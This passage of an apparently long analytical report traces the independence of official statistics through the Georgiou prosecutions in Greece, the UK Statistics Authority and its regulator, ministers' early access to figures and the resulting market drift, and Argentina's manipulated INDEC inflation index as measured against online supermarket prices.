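A second prosecution, for violation of duty, concerned how he ran the office. Greek Reporter's *Former ELSTAT Chief Georgiou Acquitted for Criminal Breach of Duty* (2016) gives two of the accusations, that he had kept his IMF post for some months after joining ELSTAT and had not convened its board as the law required. Three judges cleared him in December 2016. After a retrial in August 2017, an appeal court again cleared him on both points but convicted him of sending the corrected figures to Eurostat in November 2010 without first putting them to the board. Tsiliopoulos, in *Former ELSTAT boss found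 guilty, sentenced to two tears*, reports a two-year suspended sentence. The Supreme Court upheld it in June 2018.

The accusation about the IMF deserves more attention than his supporters usually give it. The Fund was lending to Greece and used Greek statistics to make policy, so a chief statistician who held a post there had the kind of tie that separating producers from policy users should remove. Two courts found no crime in it, and there is no sign that it affected any figure, but it gave his critics an argument against him.

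The dispute about the board is of wider interest. According to Proto Thema, the prosecutor said that Georgiou wanted to make ELSTAT "a one man's authority" at the most important moment in its history. This objection has some merit. One person is easier to capture than seven, and nobody is in a position to object if that person is wrong. A board also keeps minutes. Georgiou's defenders point to indicator 1.4, as ISI (2025) does in a later statement, and the reasoning behind the indicator seems sound. A deficit follows from data and accounting rules, so a majority vote can't change it from 15.4% to 14%. If board members vote on the number, whoever appoints them can influence it, and even an honest vote will look like a negotiation.

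A board would probably be more useful earlier in the process, questioning methods before anyone knows what result they will give, with dissents on the public record. Parliament later removed the ELSTAT board's role in such decisions. That change does not settle whether Georgiou complied with Greek law as it stood in November 2010. His defence depended on the Code prevailing over a national rule when the Code's sole-responsibility clause was not yet in the EU regulation.

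Georgiou requested that Greece's Supreme Court ask the EU's Court of Justice how to interpret the Code. The Supreme Court didn't, and gave no reasons. In March 2023 the European Court of Human Rights held that this had made the trial unfair. The Greek government challenged the ruling in June and withdrew the challenge in July, Amstat News (2023) reported. Georgiou then applied to reopen the case, and the Supreme Court agreed. The American Statistical Association (2025) gave the date of the new hearing as 19 September 2025.

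He also lost cases for "simple slander" after defending his figures against a former official's work. The American Statistical Association's *Greek Statistician Found Liable for Slander, Continues to Face Persecution* (2021) explains that under Greek law, a true statement can count as simple slander if it damages someone's reputation. A criminal court gave him a suspended one-year sentence in 2016, which the Supreme Court later annulled. In 2017, a civil court ordered him to pay damages and publish large parts of the judgment. An appeal court upheld that order in 2021, but the Supreme Court annulled the appeal ruling in May 2023.

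The Code's protections did not cover these cases. No minister dismissed Georgiou, and he served his full five-year term, to 2015. The rules on appointment and dismissal worked, but they do not protect a statistician from prosecution after a figure is published. In the small model of bias given earlier, only a false figure carries a penalty, but here the penalty fell on the person who corrected one. Chief statisticians elsewhere may well remember this when deciding whether to publish an unfavourable figure.

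On 14 September 2026 Il Sole 24 Ore's *Grecia, l'uomo della verità sui conti assolto dopo 15 anni di persecuzioni* (2026) reported that the Supreme Court had annulled Georgiou's conviction for violation of duty. Bankingnews' *Δικαιώθηκε μετά από 15 χρόνια ο άνθρωπος που «έσπασε» το απόστημα* (2026) gave a similar account that evening and called the decision an acquittal. The decision's usefulness to other statisticians depends on its grounds. A ruling that the head alone may approve the figures would settle the dispute about the board in Greek law, whereas one based on the unfairness of the earlier trial would clear Georgiou but leave that dispute unresolved.

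## A British regulator inside the same authority as the producer, 2000 to 2020

In June 2000 the British government set up the Statistics Commission, a watchdog with no basis in law. It covered official statistics of every kind, whereas Eurostat's inspectors look only at deficits and debt. *The Statistics and Registration Service Bill* (Fairbairn, Keter and Young, 2006), a briefing for MPs, describes how the Commission investigated public concerns, advised on quality and published nearly all its papers. When the Home Office sent journalists crime figures with a minister's comments the day before publication, the Commission expressed concern but could do little more. It told MPs in 2006 that it sometimes had difficulty getting answers from departments, and that the code of practice was so ambiguous that people could interpret it as they liked.

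In 2004 the Commission asked ministers to establish it in law. Low public trust gave them a reason to act. In a survey the ONS published in 2005, only 17% of people thought official statistics were free of political interference, and 59% thought the government used them dishonestly. That November Gordon Brown, then Chancellor of the Exchequer, announced a law to make the ONS independent of ministers.

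### One board for two jobs

The Treasury compared four options and chose to create an independent board that would run the ONS and also assess statistics from every department against a statutory code. The other options were to leave the system alone, to move all production into an office within Parliament, similar to the National Audit Office, which audits government spending, or to give the Statistics Commission legal powers and leave the ONS under ministers.

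According to Fairbairn and colleagues, the Treasury had two objections to a stronger Commission. The ONS would remain under ministers' direct control, so people would still suspect interference, and there might be "two competing centres of statistical authority and expertise". The first objection is weak because Parliament could have both freed the ONS from ministers and given legal powers to a separate Commission, a combination that none of the Treasury's four options included. The second is stronger. A regulator needs people who can tell a sound seasonal adjustment from a poor one, and many of them already worked for government. Public disputes between two expert bodies might also have left users unsure which to believe, though a regulator has to disagree with the producer sometimes to be useful. Cost may have mattered too, since the Treasury expected closing the Commission to pay for part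 of the new board.

The economist John Kay thought the real reason for abolishing the Commission was its independence. He wrote in *Independence for national statistics* (2007) that it was to go, "having made the mistake of actually being independent". He would have preferred a board that answered to Parliament and had professional rather than managerial duties. Michael Fallon, the Conservative MP who had led a Commons inquiry into the plans, said in Public Finance's *Flawed Statistics Bill needs modifying, say critics* (2007) that the Bill was "not a significant improvement on the existing arrangements". His sub-committee had wanted a clearer line between the National Statistician, who would run production, and the board that would oversee the whole system.

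Critics also objected that ministers would keep the power to decide which of their departments' figures to submit for "National Statistics" status, the label for statistics that met the code. Lord Moser, who as Sir Claus had criticised the Rayner review, called the arrangement "a formula for lack of trust". The ONS produced only 250 of 1,450 official datasets, according to Public Finance's *MPs call for more independent statistics* (2006). Departments produced most of the rest. The Home Office estimated that about 12% of its 165 outputs had National Statistics status.

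Alison Macfarlane, a professor at City University, gave MPs an example of what could happen outside the code. A minister announced that live music was thriving, with 1.7 million gigs, citing a survey his department had commissioned. Nobody could check the claim until the survey report came out six weeks later. John Healey, the Treasury minister responsible, replied that a code covering all government data would have to set a lower standard, so it was better to hold the most important figures to a high one. That is a fair defence of having two tiers, but not of letting ministers choose which figures go into the upper tier.

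The *Statistics and Registration Service Act 2007* became law in July 2007. It created a Statistics Board, which took the name UK Statistics Authority and began work in April 2008. The critics won some changes. The Bill had given the board the aim of safeguarding quality, good practice and comprehensiveness. The Act also refers to statistics that "serve the public good", in the wording of its explanatory notes (*Background to Part 1*). The Cabinet Office became responsible for the authority within government. Moser had preferred it to the Treasury because it had less interest in any particular set of figures.

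The government relied on internal rules to separate producing statistics from assessing them under one board. The Bill created a Head of Assessment, whom the board's non-executive members would appoint. This person could not help produce the board's own statistics or stand in for the National Statistician. The National Statistician was excluded from deliberations about assessing those statistics. The board also had to stop staff who produced a statistic from advising on its assessment.

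### Making the separation visible

These rules did not satisfy everyone. In Parallel Parliament's *United Kingdom Statistics Authority Debate* (2011), Bernard Jenkin, who chaired the Commons committee responsible for the authority, said that production and oversight were "not directly separated in the way that one would expect". He thought this made the chair's independence especially important, but that safeguard depends heavily on who is appointed.

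In 2016 Sir Charles Bean, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, reviewed Britain's economic statistics for the government. He wanted the regulator to be more distinct but to remain inside the authority. Andrew Tyrie, who chaired the Commons Treasury committee, had urged him to go further. According to Civil Service World's *Cabinet Office should lose responsibility for official statistics to halt deterioration*, Tyrie saw an "inherent tension" in the authority's dual role. Public Finance's *Treasury committee chair calls for improved statistics oversight* reported that he had proposed a small advisory body that would regularly examine the quality of ONS figures and have a public duty to blow the whistle. The proposed body resembled the Statistics Commission, which Parliament had wound up eight years earlier, but would have had a firmer duty to speak out.

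The government did not change the law. In November 2016 the authority turned its Monitoring and Assessment team into the Office for Statistics Regulation (OSR), which had its own name, website and annual report, but its staff still worked for the authority that ran the ONS.

Jenkin's committee returned to the subject in July 2019 and recommended splitting the authority into two bodies. Presenting the report, he told the Commons that the dual role had "compromised" the authority's ability to ensure that statistics served the public good (Parallel Parliament, *Public Administration and Constitutional Affairs Committee*, 2019). His main evidence was the Retail Prices Index (RPI), an inflation measure used to set rail fares and student loan interest. A mistake in collecting prices had distorted it for almost a decade. He asked why the OSR had never publicly criticised the government for continuing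 to use it.

The RPI only partly supports the case for a split. The authority was willing to downgrade its own work, since in 2013 it removed the National Statistics label from the index, which its own ONS produced. The authority's chair told the committee in a written reply that some changes to the index needed the Chancellor's consent, a requirement that applied to no other statistic (Norgrove, 2019). He had recommended in March 2019 that publication stop at some future date, but the Chancellor would consult only on a change between 2025 and 2030. A fully separate regulator would have faced the same obstacle, but it might have pressed the ONS harder and sooner because it would not have shared the ONS's embarrassment.

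Jenkin recognised that legislation was unlikely soon. In the meantime, his committee wanted the non-executives to supervise the OSR, and suggested giving it separate premises. Norgrove considered a new law unnecessary but agreed that the separation should be more visible to outsiders. He promised to publish the minutes of the board's Regulation Committee, which oversees the OSR, and to give that committee a role in the OSR's budget. In 2020 the OSR's head became an additional accounting officer, an official who answers personally for the use of public money, so the National Statistician does not control the OSR's budget.

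The committee's next chair, William Wragg, later told Lievesley that these steps were "helpful and sufficient to address previous concerns". She agreed in her 2024 review, before the failures in British labour statistics reopened the question. MPs had said only a new law could resolve the conflict, so it is a little odd that they were content without one. The changes may have worked better than they expected, or the issue may have become less pressing as the dispute over the RPI moved towards a settlement.

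### Who appoints, manages and pays

The table describes the safeguards and their basis. It draws on the 2006 Bill, Lievesley's review and the Office for Statistics Regulation's *Statement on OSR's separation from ONS*.

| Matter | Arrangement | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Authority's chair | The monarch appoints, on ministers' advice | Statute |
| Other non-executive members | The Minister for the Cabinet Office appoints, after consulting the chair and the devolved governments | Statute |
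| Regulator's head | The non-executive members appoint | Statute |
| Judgments on ONS statistics | The National Statistician takes no part | Statute |
| Regulation Committee | Four non-executives and the regulator's head are members | Practice, within limits set by statute |
| Attendance at the committee | ONS staff may not attend, but on rare occasions may brief members before the meeting starts | Practice |
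| Line management | The authority's chair manages the regulator's head, who manages all OSR staff through a senior team | Practice |
| Budget | The regulator's head proposes it, the Regulation Committee reviews it and the full board approves it | Practice |
| Accounting for the money | The regulator's head is a second accounting officer | Practice |
| Press statements and evidence to Parliament | The regulator's head decides, without ONS clearance | Practice |

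The law bars the National Statistician from taking part in judgments on the ONS's own figures. The committee's procedures go further and exclude ONS staff from all its meetings, even when members are discussing another department. The regulator's financial independence is harder to assess. The Office for Statistics Regulation says that ONS executives have no role in setting its budget, yet the board that approves it includes the National Statistician and, in rotation, a deputy. They presumably leave the decision to the other members, but a rule in the Act would give better assurance.

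The authority could reverse much of this without asking Parliament. Lievesley recommended writing some of the practices into the Act, including the regulator's separate reporting line and accounting status. In the Cabinet Office's *Government response to the Independent Review of the UK Statistics Authority*, ministers agreed in principle but said legislating was not a current priority.

The wording of the Act mattered in a later dispute, in September 2025, when the Cabinet Office minister, Pat McFadden, had to defend a new structure with two permanent secretaries at the top of the organisation. Beyond the Vote (2025), a site that summarises parliamentary papers, quotes him as calling it "unusual but not unlawful", because the Act did not mention the status of principal accounting officer. The same argument could apply to the regulator's own accounting status. McFadden also explained why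 no member of the authority's board would sit on the panel recruiting its next chair. That panel was choosing the future line manager of the regulator's head, so ministers have an indirect influence on the OSR that its separation from the ONS does not reduce.

### How an assessment works

The OSR judges statistics against its code, now in edition 3.0. The code has three pillars. Trustworthiness is about the people and organisations behind a figure, quality is about the data and methods, and value is about whether the figure helps the people who need it.

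If the education department wanted accreditation for a new series on school absence, it would have to ask the OSR for an assessment, because the OSR cannot impose one on statistics that have never been accredited. The National Statistician makes the request for the ONS's own statistics. Once a series is accredited, the OSR can reassess it without being asked.

The department then has to supply the information the OSR needs. Under trustworthiness, the assessors would ask who chose the release date and whether the chief statistician could overrule the press office. Under quality, they would ask whether all schools recorded a late pupil in the same way, and how the department would know if some did not. Under value, they would ask parents, councils and researchers whether they could find and use the figures. An assessment mostly tests whether the producer knows its own data, because the assessors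 do not recount the pupils in thousands of schools.

The assessors write a report listing what the department must put right, and the Regulation Committee discusses and approves it. After the report is published, the department makes the changes and the OSR decides whether they are enough. If the series meets the code, the law requires the authority to accredit it. If the series later falls short, the authority can remove the accreditation after a reassessment. The department can still publish the figures without accreditation, and ministers can still quote them.

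### How a complaint about a minister works

Anyone can complain to the OSR about a politician's use of a figure, and staff start a sizeable share of cases themselves, according to Norgrove. They trace the number to its source, ask the department's statisticians how it was calculated, and consider whether the minister's wording would mislead people about something important. Staff can resolve a minor error with a private message to the department. The regulator's head or the authority's chair writes a public letter if the misuse is serious or repeated.

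In September 2017 Boris Johnson, then foreign secretary, repeated the claim that Britain would regain control of about £350 million a week on leaving the European Union. The figure was roughly Britain's contribution before subtracting its rebate and the money the EU spent in the country. The authority's chair wrote publicly that the claim was "a clear misuse of official statistics". Johnson wrote back to dispute the criticism and did not withdraw the claim.

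According to a transcript from UK Parliament, Hetan Shah, who then ran the Royal Statistical Society, told MPs in 2019 that such interventions had made the authority "a moral authority" that treated the political parties even-handedly. But Jenkin told the Commons that the authority's choice of targets sometimes seemed "rather capricious", although he thought that punishing politicians for false figures would conflict with free speech.

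The OSR cannot compel a minister to correct a speech, or fine one who refuses. It cannot make a department submit its statistics for accreditation, adopt a particular method or pay for a larger sample. It also does not set the rules on how long before publication ministers in other departments can see figures. Its main sanctions are publicity and the withdrawal of accreditation, which work best on people who care about their reputation for accuracy. Statisticians generally do, but a minister may decide that another day of headlines about a disputed figure is worth a reprimand.

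### Police-recorded crime loses its label, 2014

England and Wales have two main measures of crime. One is the number of offences the police record, and the other is an estimate from a household survey in which people report crimes they have experienced, whether or not they told the police. Both measures fell for years, but between 2006/07 and 2011/12 the police count of comparable offences fell by 33% and the survey estimate by only 17%, according to an ONS analysis of January 2013. The police count therefore fell by about a fifth relative to the survey estimate.

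Victims might have been reporting less, and the survey has errors of its own. But the police also had a motive to under-record crime, because commanders and ministers judged forces by their recorded crime. The officer who heard a victim's account decided whether to record an offence and which one. In November 2013 James Patrick, a Metropolitan Police constable, told Jenkin's committee that colleagues were downgrading burglaries and other crimes to less serious offences. He resigned the following year, saying that the force had mistreated him for speaking out.

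In January 2014 the authority removed the National Statistics label from police-recorded crime. The figures remained official statistics, although Jenkin later told the Commons that they had lost that designation. The strongest evidence of under-recording came in November 2014, when the police inspectorate published *Crime-recording: making the victim count*. Its inspectors had checked a sample of reports from all 43 forces in England and Wales, and estimated that the police failed to record 19% of the crimes the public reported, or more than 800,000 a year. The share was 26% for sexual offences and 33% for violence.

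An earlier reform had not prevented this. In 2006 the Statistics Commission had recommended structurally separating the production of crime statistics from the Home Office's policy work, and in 2012 the ONS took over publication. That put more distance between ministers and the published figures, but the officers who recorded the crimes still had a stake in the count. The figures had kept the National Statistics label while the gap with the survey widened, and it took a whistleblower and a parliamentary inquiry to prompt action.

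The decision is also some evidence against the complaint that the authority was too close to its own producer, because the authority took the label away from figures that the ONS published. But most of the blame lay with police forces. The authority's removal of the label from the RPI the year before is better evidence of independence, because the ONS itself was at fault.

Afterwards the regulator paid more attention to where data came from. In 2015 it issued guidance on the quality of administrative data, the records organisations keep for their own purposes, such as police crime reports or hospital admissions. Producers now have to understand how people create those records and what might tempt them to distort the numbers, and check more thoroughly where the risk or the public interest is greater.

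The inspectorate examined police forces individually and published its findings on each. By the early 2020s it estimated that they were recording more than 90% of reported crimes. The loss of the label probably helped to get the problem taken seriously, but the inspectors probably deserve most of the credit for the improvement because, unlike the statistics regulator, they could go into police stations and compare victims' calls with the crime records.

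Better recording made the trend in crime harder to read. If the public reports 1,000 crimes in each of two years, and the police record 81% of them in the first and 92% in the second, recorded crime rises 14%, from 810 to 920. The police had missed a third of violent offences, and raising the recording rate from 67% to 90% would by itself increase recorded violence by 34%. A reader who saw only the police figures in those years could easily have mistaken more honest recording for a rise in crime. Ten years after the authority's decision, the police-recorded crime statistics had still not regained their accreditation.

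## Ministers' early sight of statistics, from 2008

The Statistics and Registration Service Act 2007 allowed the UK Statistics Authority to set standards for every part of statistical work except pre-release access, which means showing finished figures to ministers and officials before the public receives them. Ministers kept the power to write the rules on early access.

### What early sight allows

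Suppose a health minister learns on Wednesday morning that figures due on Thursday will show longer waits for hospital treatment. The minister has a day to prepare a response, but cannot change the figures. The press office can look for a group of patients whose waits got shorter and write a statement about them. The department can announce new clinics on Thursday morning, so that the two stories compete for attention. The opposition's health spokesman sees the figures at 9.30 on Thursday and may have to comment before reading past the first page. Anyone given the figures early could also pass them to a journalist or a trader.

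People who see statistics early can also press statisticians to change how they present a result. The UK Statistics Authority's *Pre-Release Access to Official Statistics* (2010), a review of the rules, describes how early readers might question the order of the tables, the year used for comparison, or whether a change is a trend or a fluctuation. Officials routinely comment on draft policy documents and may treat a draft statistical release the same way. The review found little opportunity to alter the figures themselves so late, but noted that early access can inhibit statisticians and make outsiders suspicious even if nobody interferes.

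The case for early access starts from ministers' duty to answer for their departments. If a release shows a sharp rise in deaths in prison, people will reasonably want to know that morning what the justice secretary intends to do. A minister who has already read the figures and questioned officials can give a better answer and is less likely to misdescribe the figures. Ministers are also formally responsible for many of the statistics their departments publish. Supporters of early access therefore argue that the rules should deal with misuse without restricting access.

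The authority replied that people expect instant comment from ministers because early access has made it possible, so the expectation can't justify the access. It suggested leaving perhaps an hour after publication in which only the statisticians' explanation would be public. Ministers have had no routine early sight of the unemployment rate since 2017, yet Pat McFadden still commented in the news coverage of the April 2026 figures, which gives the authority's view some support. But a familiar headline rate is easier to react to than a long report on hospital safety, so the argument for early access is stronger for some departmental statistics.

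### The Order of 2008

Under official guidance since 1984, only people who strictly needed sensitive figures early were supposed to see them, and only for the minimum time. In practice, ministers could see some statistics up to five days before publication. During the debates on the 2007 Act, the House of Lords wanted the new authority to decide the rules. The government and the Commons thought early access was too important to ministers and departments to leave to the authority, and the Act barred it from covering early access in the code. In its review, the authority took this as implicit recognition that it might well disagree with Whitehall.

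The government promised tighter limits on early access, and *The Pre-release Access to Official Statistics Order 2008* (2008) came into force that December. In the UK Statistics Authority's *Pre-release access to official statistics* (2008), the Authority's chair, Sir Michael Scholar, welcomed the draft order as the first formal restriction on such access.

Under the Order, one person at each producer, normally the head of profession for statistics, decides who gets access. That person can grant it only if they believe that refusing would significantly impede someone's ability to answer questions, make a statement or take action around the time of release. The likely public benefit must also outweigh the likely damage to public trust in official statistics. Eligible recipients include ministers, heads of departments, others who answer to the public for a policy or service, and anyone who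 needs the figures to advise them. The head of profession must keep the number of recipients to a minimum.

Recipients can normally see a statistic no more than 24 hours before publication. In exceptional circumstances the head of profession may allow longer if the benefit "significantly outweighs" the harm, but must publish the reasons and inform the authority. The producer must publish recipients' job titles and organisations no later than the statistic. Recipients may not disclose the figures or hint at the direction of a trend, and they must sign a declaration before seeing anything that could move markets. Separate provisions cover the Bank of England and journalists.

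The Order bars recipients from using early access for political advantage, except to prepare answers and statements. A minister may therefore spend the day devising the most flattering account of a bad figure. The announcement of new clinics is harder to judge, because ministers may receive figures early in order to take action but may not act for political advantage, and an outsider would struggle to prove which they had done.

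The authority's review found two ways around the time limit. The limit does not apply to people who help to produce or check a statistic, so a department can describe a policy official as a quality checker and share the figures at any stage. It also does not apply to management information, the internal counts from which departments compile some statistics, even when these counts barely differ from the final statistics.

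Enforcement starts inside the department. At DHSC, the health department, the head of profession reports breaches to the National Statistician and can remove an offender from the access list, but may deal with minor cases informally. The regulator, the UK Statistics Authority, also enforces the rules, which policy users wrote for themselves. According to its *Pre-release access*, the Authority treats the rules as part of its code and assesses whether producers follow them. It can withdraw a statistic's accreditation over a breach.

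Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland made their own Orders. Northern Ireland adopted the 24-hour limit, while Scotland and Wales allowed five days. In 2010 the authority proposed a maximum of three hours throughout the United Kingdom, as a Commons committee had in 2006. The proposal failed, according to *Appeal to Cabinet Office over government data leaks grabs headlines*, from the Adam Smith Institute, a free-market think tank.

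### The ONS ends routine access, 2017

The Order required heads of profession to keep the number of people with early access to a minimum, but the number who saw GDP figures early grew from 10 or 11 between 2006 and 2009 to 20 in 2010, 39 in 2011 and about 50 from 2015 to 2017. Kurov, Sancetta and Wolfe (2022) report these figures, which they obtained through a freedom of information request, in *Drift Begone! Release Policies and Preannouncement Informed Trading*.

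In December 2016 John Pullinger, then National Statistician, told the authority's board that early access was increasing and damaging trust. From 1 March 2017 he allowed fewer people to see ONS figures early, and for less time. PoliticsHome's *Ministers' early access to official statistics comes to an end* (2017) reported that this followed cases in which figures had been leaked or released early. By June he had decided that the changes were not working. The board advised him to stop early access, and 114 academics and other experts had criticised the practice in a letter to The Times. In *Ending pre-release access to official statistics produced by ONS*, Pullinger (2017) announced that early access would end on 1 July, apart from exceptional cases. In *Letter from Sir David Norgrove to John Pullinger 15 June 2017*, Norgrove (2017) welcomed the decision on the authority's behalf and called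 equality of access "a fundamental principle".

Pullinger needed no new law because the Order sets out who may receive figures early but does not oblige anyone to provide them. He applied the Order's own test and concluded that the damage to trust outweighed the benefit. A head of profession in a ministry could in principle reach the same conclusion, but would have to refuse the minister in charge of the department. Pullinger did not work for a minister, which probably helps explain why the ONS acted and the departments didn't.

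The ONS publishes a list of its exceptions, with eight entries for 2025. Three are exchanges of letters with the Bank of England, which may need inflation or labour market figures for an interest rate decision due shortly before their release. Others cover crime, migration and population projections. Migration figures are among the most politically sensitive the ONS produces, so an exception for them needs a particularly good reason.

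Journalists kept a more limited form of early access. The ONS briefed accredited news agencies under secure conditions until March 2020, when it moved its market-sensitive releases from 9.30am to 7.00am. *James Benford to Ed Humpherson*, a December 2025 letter from the ONS to the head of the Office for Statistics Regulation, promised that before the end of 2026 the ONS would review release times and the case for bringing back the briefings.

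### Price movements before publication

Leaks are difficult to catch, but trading on them may affect market prices. Someone who learns that retail sales were better than expected can buy pounds before the announcement and sell them afterwards. If such purchases are large enough, the pound starts to rise before the news is public, a pattern economists call drift.

Kurov and colleagues looked for drift in futures contracts on the pound against the dollar between January 2012 and December 2019. This gave them five and a half years with early access and two and a half years without it. For each release, they calculated how far the result differed from what professional forecasters had expected:

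surprise = (published figure − median forecast) / standard deviation of such differences.

If forecasters expect monthly inflation of 0.2%, the published figure is 0.4% and the standard deviation is 0.1 points, the surprise is 2. The researchers estimated how far a surprise of 1 moved the pound from 90 minutes before publication to five minutes after, and how much of that movement came before publication. Six of the ten releases they tested moved the pound. The table gives the results for before July 2017 in basis points (hundredths of 1%).

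| Release | Producer | Total movement | Movement before release | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail sales | ONS | 22.4 | 10.4 | 46% |
| Consumer prices | ONS | 14.6 | 7.2 | 50% |
| Industrial production | ONS | 11.5 | 3.5 | 30% |
| GDP | ONS | 6.2 | None detected | – |
| Manufacturing survey | Private | 11.1 | None detected | – |
| Construction survey | Private | 4.0 | None detected | – |

Someone who knew of a retail sales surprise of 1 and took a £10 million position could have expected to gain about £22,000, before costs. The drift became statistically clear about 30 minutes before publication, although recipients had the figures for a day. In the researchers' model, the best time to trade is about 50 minutes before the release, because buying too early risks losing money on unrelated news and buying at the last moment pushes up the price.

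After the ONS ended early access, the drift before its market-moving releases fell by about 94%. This estimate is based on only about 30 releases of each figure from this period, and its margin of error allows for up to about a third of the drift to have remained. The pound's reaction on release strengthened by 32%, as one would expect if less of the news had already reached the market. Its reaction to the private surveys weakened over the same period, so traders had not simply become more sensitive to British economic news.

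The study is good evidence that some traders had useful information before July 2017 and lost most of that advantage afterwards. It cannot identify a leak or show whether one came from a minister, an adviser or an official, and Kurov and colleagues acknowledge that they can't settle the source conclusively. It is hard to see why the advantage would have mostly disappeared when the ONS changed its rules if it had come from better forecasts based on public data, or from buying private data such as satellite images.

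A more plausible rival explanation is that people trading on leaks stopped because they feared being caught. According to REF 2021, a national assessment of university research, Wall Street Journal reporters had applied an earlier version of the method to British data, and their articles prompted discussion at the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates markets. The private surveys don't help to rule this explanation out, because they showed no drift to begin with. According to the same assessment, the earlier research contributed to the ONS's decision, so the researchers had some stake in finding that the change had worked.

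About 50 people saw the GDP figures early, but there was no detectable drift. Perhaps the recipients kept the figures to themselves, or perhaps GDP moved the pound too little to be worth the risk. A long list of recipients does not by itself mean that traders are getting the figures.

Exchange rates also can't show whether ministers used early access to prepare a favourable account or to time other news. Statistics on hospitals or courts rarely move markets, so the case for ending early access to them rests mainly on fairness and public trust.

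### Where practice stands in 2026

The 2017 decision applied only to ONS statistics, and early access continues elsewhere. A *Pre-release access list* (2026) published on 19 August lets 12 post holders in the Prime Minister's Office see one release 24 hours early. They include the prime minister, an expert adviser on health and four people who work in press or communications. The Ministry of Justice's *Pre-release list* (2026) also names a chief press officer and a media officer. The culture department (DCMS)'s *Release Practice Policy* (2026) justifies early access by ministers' need to answer questions and to comment or act on matters for which they are democratically responsible. With so many press staff on the lists, preparing the government's account is evidently one of the main uses of early access.

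Lievesley was surprised to find in her 2024 review that other departments still allowed early access. In Scotland, ministers could see figures up to five days before publication. She considered this out of step with international good practice and thought the inconsistency could undermine trust. She recommended that the Cabinet Office and the devolved legislatures amend their Orders to follow the ONS. However, Kurov and colleagues, citing a 2020 article by the former Greek chief statistician Andreas Georgiou, list eight countries that still gave officials early access to economic statistics, including France, Germany and Canada.

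The Cabinet Office rejected the recommendation and said it had no plans to change the arrangements. It argued that departments needed time for "a considered policy and media response" and that robust processes existed for dealing with breaches. Those processes may deter leaks, but they do not remove the head start that the Order allows ministers in presenting the figures.

In 2026 the Royal Statistical Society again asked ministers to end their early access to statistics. It pointed out that under the Ministerial Code, the government's rules on ministers' conduct, ministers should "be mindful" of the statistical code, which allows early access only for production, quality assurance and operational purposes. Departments can reply that the authority treats the Orders as part of the statistical code, so anyone who follows an Order complies with both codes. Earlier ministers had told the society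 that the government would review the practice internally.

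## What studies found when measurers had a stake in the figures, 2007 to 2022

British ministers who see a statistic a day early can prepare their response, but they can't change the number. Argentina's government did change its official inflation rate, which was far below the rise in shop prices from 2007 to 2015. Economists could measure the gap because other people were also collecting prices. Researchers have made similar comparisons for pollution audits in India, school and vaccination records in Africa, and economic growth in autocracies. In each case, someone with a stake in a figure could influence it, and researchers looked for a second measurement outside that person's control.

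### The takeover of Argentina's statistical office

Argentina's inflation reached 12.3% in 2005, as the economy recovered from a severe crisis. The next year the government pressed the national statistics office, INDEC, to change how it measured prices. *Learning from Potentially Biased Statistics* (Cavallo, Cruces and Perez-Truglia, 2016) reports that officials asked INDEC to reveal which shops its prices came from. They also wanted it to make automatic substitutions that would give less weight to the items with the highest inflation, and to use controlled prices even where shops had none of the controlled goods for sale.

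In January 2007 the government suspended Graciela Bevacqua, who ran the prices department. It dismissed her in February and gave her job to Beatriz Paglieri, an assistant to Guillermo Moreno, the secretary of interior commerce. Published monthly inflation fell from 1.1% in January to 0.4% in February. INDEC stopped publishing several detailed price series and announced "methodological changes" but never disclosed what they were. Its employees told the public what had happened and demonstrated every month. Because the government could dismiss the person responsible for the index, it did not need to falsify thousands of shop prices or change the law.

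Private economists began to publish their own estimates. In early 2011 Moreno asked them for their methods, most refused, and in March the government fined some of them 500,000 pesos. A judge rejected the fines in May, but in September the government threatened the economists with criminal prosecution. Opposition members of Congress, who were immune from prosecution, published an average of the private estimates instead. Asking a producer to explain its methods is normally reasonable, and the UN Principles require official agencies to explain theirs, but this government used the demand against its critics after concealing its own methods.

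The IMF censured Argentina in February 2013 over the quality of its statistics. INDEC introduced a new price index in January 2014. Its monthly inflation rates were at first similar to the private estimates but diverged again within a few months. That April the government announced that it would stop publishing the official poverty index.

The takeover of INDEC had taken about two months. Its reversal began when Mauricio Macri, from the opposition, became president in December 2015. INDEC's new director, Jorge Todesca, compared the office to "scorched earth" and suspended its price indexes, which left the country without a consumer price index from its national statistical office for half a year. Bevacqua returned as technical director and estimated that a new index would take eight months, but she lost her job again in February 2016. INDEC published a new index that June, and the IMF lifted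 its censure in November.

### Measuring inflation from supermarket websites

Alberto Cavallo, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, collected prices in a way that the Argentine government could not easily obstruct. Every day from October 2007 to March 2011, his software recorded the price of every product on the website of Argentina's largest supermarket chain (Cavallo 2013, *Online and Official Price Indexes*). He did the same for one supermarket each in Brazil, Chile, Colombia and Venezuela.

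He turned the prices into an index in three steps. Within each category of goods, he calculated the geometric mean of the day's price changes. If a shop sells two kinds of milk and one rises 10% while the other stays the same, the category rises by √(1.10 × 1.00) − 1, or 4.9%. He then multiplied the daily changes together to get an index for each category. Finally, he averaged the category indexes using weights from the official consumer price index. If milk has three times the weight of bread, and bread prices haven't moved, the combined index rises by three quarters of 4.9%, or 3.7%.

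Annual inflation in Argentina averaged 20.14% on the online index and 8.38% in the comparable official figures. Between October 2007 and March 2011, the online index more than doubled, while the official one rose by 35%. The false index also distorted other statistics. Cavallo estimated that 25.9% of Argentines were poor in early 2011. The official figure was only 9.9%, because the official poverty line had not kept up with the cost of food.

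Although one supermarket does not represent a whole economy, the method came close to official inflation in the other four countries. The average annual rate in Chile was 3.00% online and 3.19% in official data, and in Venezuela it was 27.43% and 29.38%. In Argentina, data from a second, online-only supermarket also gave much higher inflation than INDEC's, as did an index of the 597 products that had been under price controls at some point. When striking farmers blocked roads and caused shortages in March 2008, the online price of a basic basket of food jumped, but INDEC's price for the same basket barely changed.

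Cavallo also had an interest. According to his project's website, Inflación Verdadera (2017), the work on Argentina led to PriceStats, a private company that estimates inflation from online prices. A discredited official index was good publicity for such a company. Other estimates help to address this concern about bias, although some of their producers had interests too, including Bevacqua, who ran one after the government had dismissed her. The most useful check is probably an index that combined consumer prices from nine provincial statistical offices, because these were public bodies that collected their own prices. It also diverged from INDEC's index straight after the takeover. On average, the unofficial measures showed annual inflation about 10 percentage points higher than the official rate.

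It is still unclear how INDEC arrived at its numbers. Cavallo found that he could closely reproduce the official index by taking one third of the online inflation rate each day. He suggested that somebody was altering the total at the end of the process, which only a handful of people saw, rather than the individual prices. This explanation fits the data well, but that doesn't prove it is correct.

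### What the false index cost a bondholder

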